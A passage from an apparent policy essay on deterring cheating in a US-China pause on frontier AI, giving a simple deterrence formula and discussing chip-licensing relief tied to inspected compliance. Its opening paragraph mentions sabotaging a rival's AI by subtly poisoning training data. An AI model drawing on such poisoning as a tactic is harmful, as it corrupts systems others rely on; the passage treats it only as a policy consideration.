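Sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Washington could not reveal a specific weakness in a Chinese data center without prompting engineers to fix it, and developers whose data had been subtly poisoned might just think their model had turned out badly. AI Frontiers itself warns that retaliatory sabotage could spiral into wider conflict. An attack based on a false alarm would probably end a pause that both countries had been keeping.

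### Punishing only the cheater

A false alarm weakens every kind of threat. Let p be the chance that a cheating state suffers a penalty, q the chance that an honest one suffers it anyway, F the size of the penalty and G the gain from cheating. The penalty deters cheating only if

(p − q)F ≥ G.

If a cheating state has a two-in-three chance of punishment and an honest one has none, the penalty must be at least 1.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If an honest state has a one-in-five chance of being punished by mistake, the penalty must be about 2.1 times the gain. If both are equally likely to be punished, no penalty is large enough, because cheating does not raise the state's chance of punishment.

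A threat offers no reassurance unless it comes with a promise not to punish compliance. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made much the same point in the 1960s. Iraq had little reason to be honest once Washington said that disarming would not be enough to end sanctions. Chinese officials could make a similar objection to Amodei's September plan, which asked China to cooperate while denying it chips.

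Washington could link relief to compliance, for example by licensing a fixed number of chips for each quarter in which inspectors confirmed the pause. But every shipment would let China advance faster if it later abandoned the pause. Placing the chips in third-party custody, or offering lower tariffs instead, would be safer. Beijing would still have to believe that the next president would honor the arrangement, and after the US withdrawal from the Iran deal, it would probably want much of the relief early.
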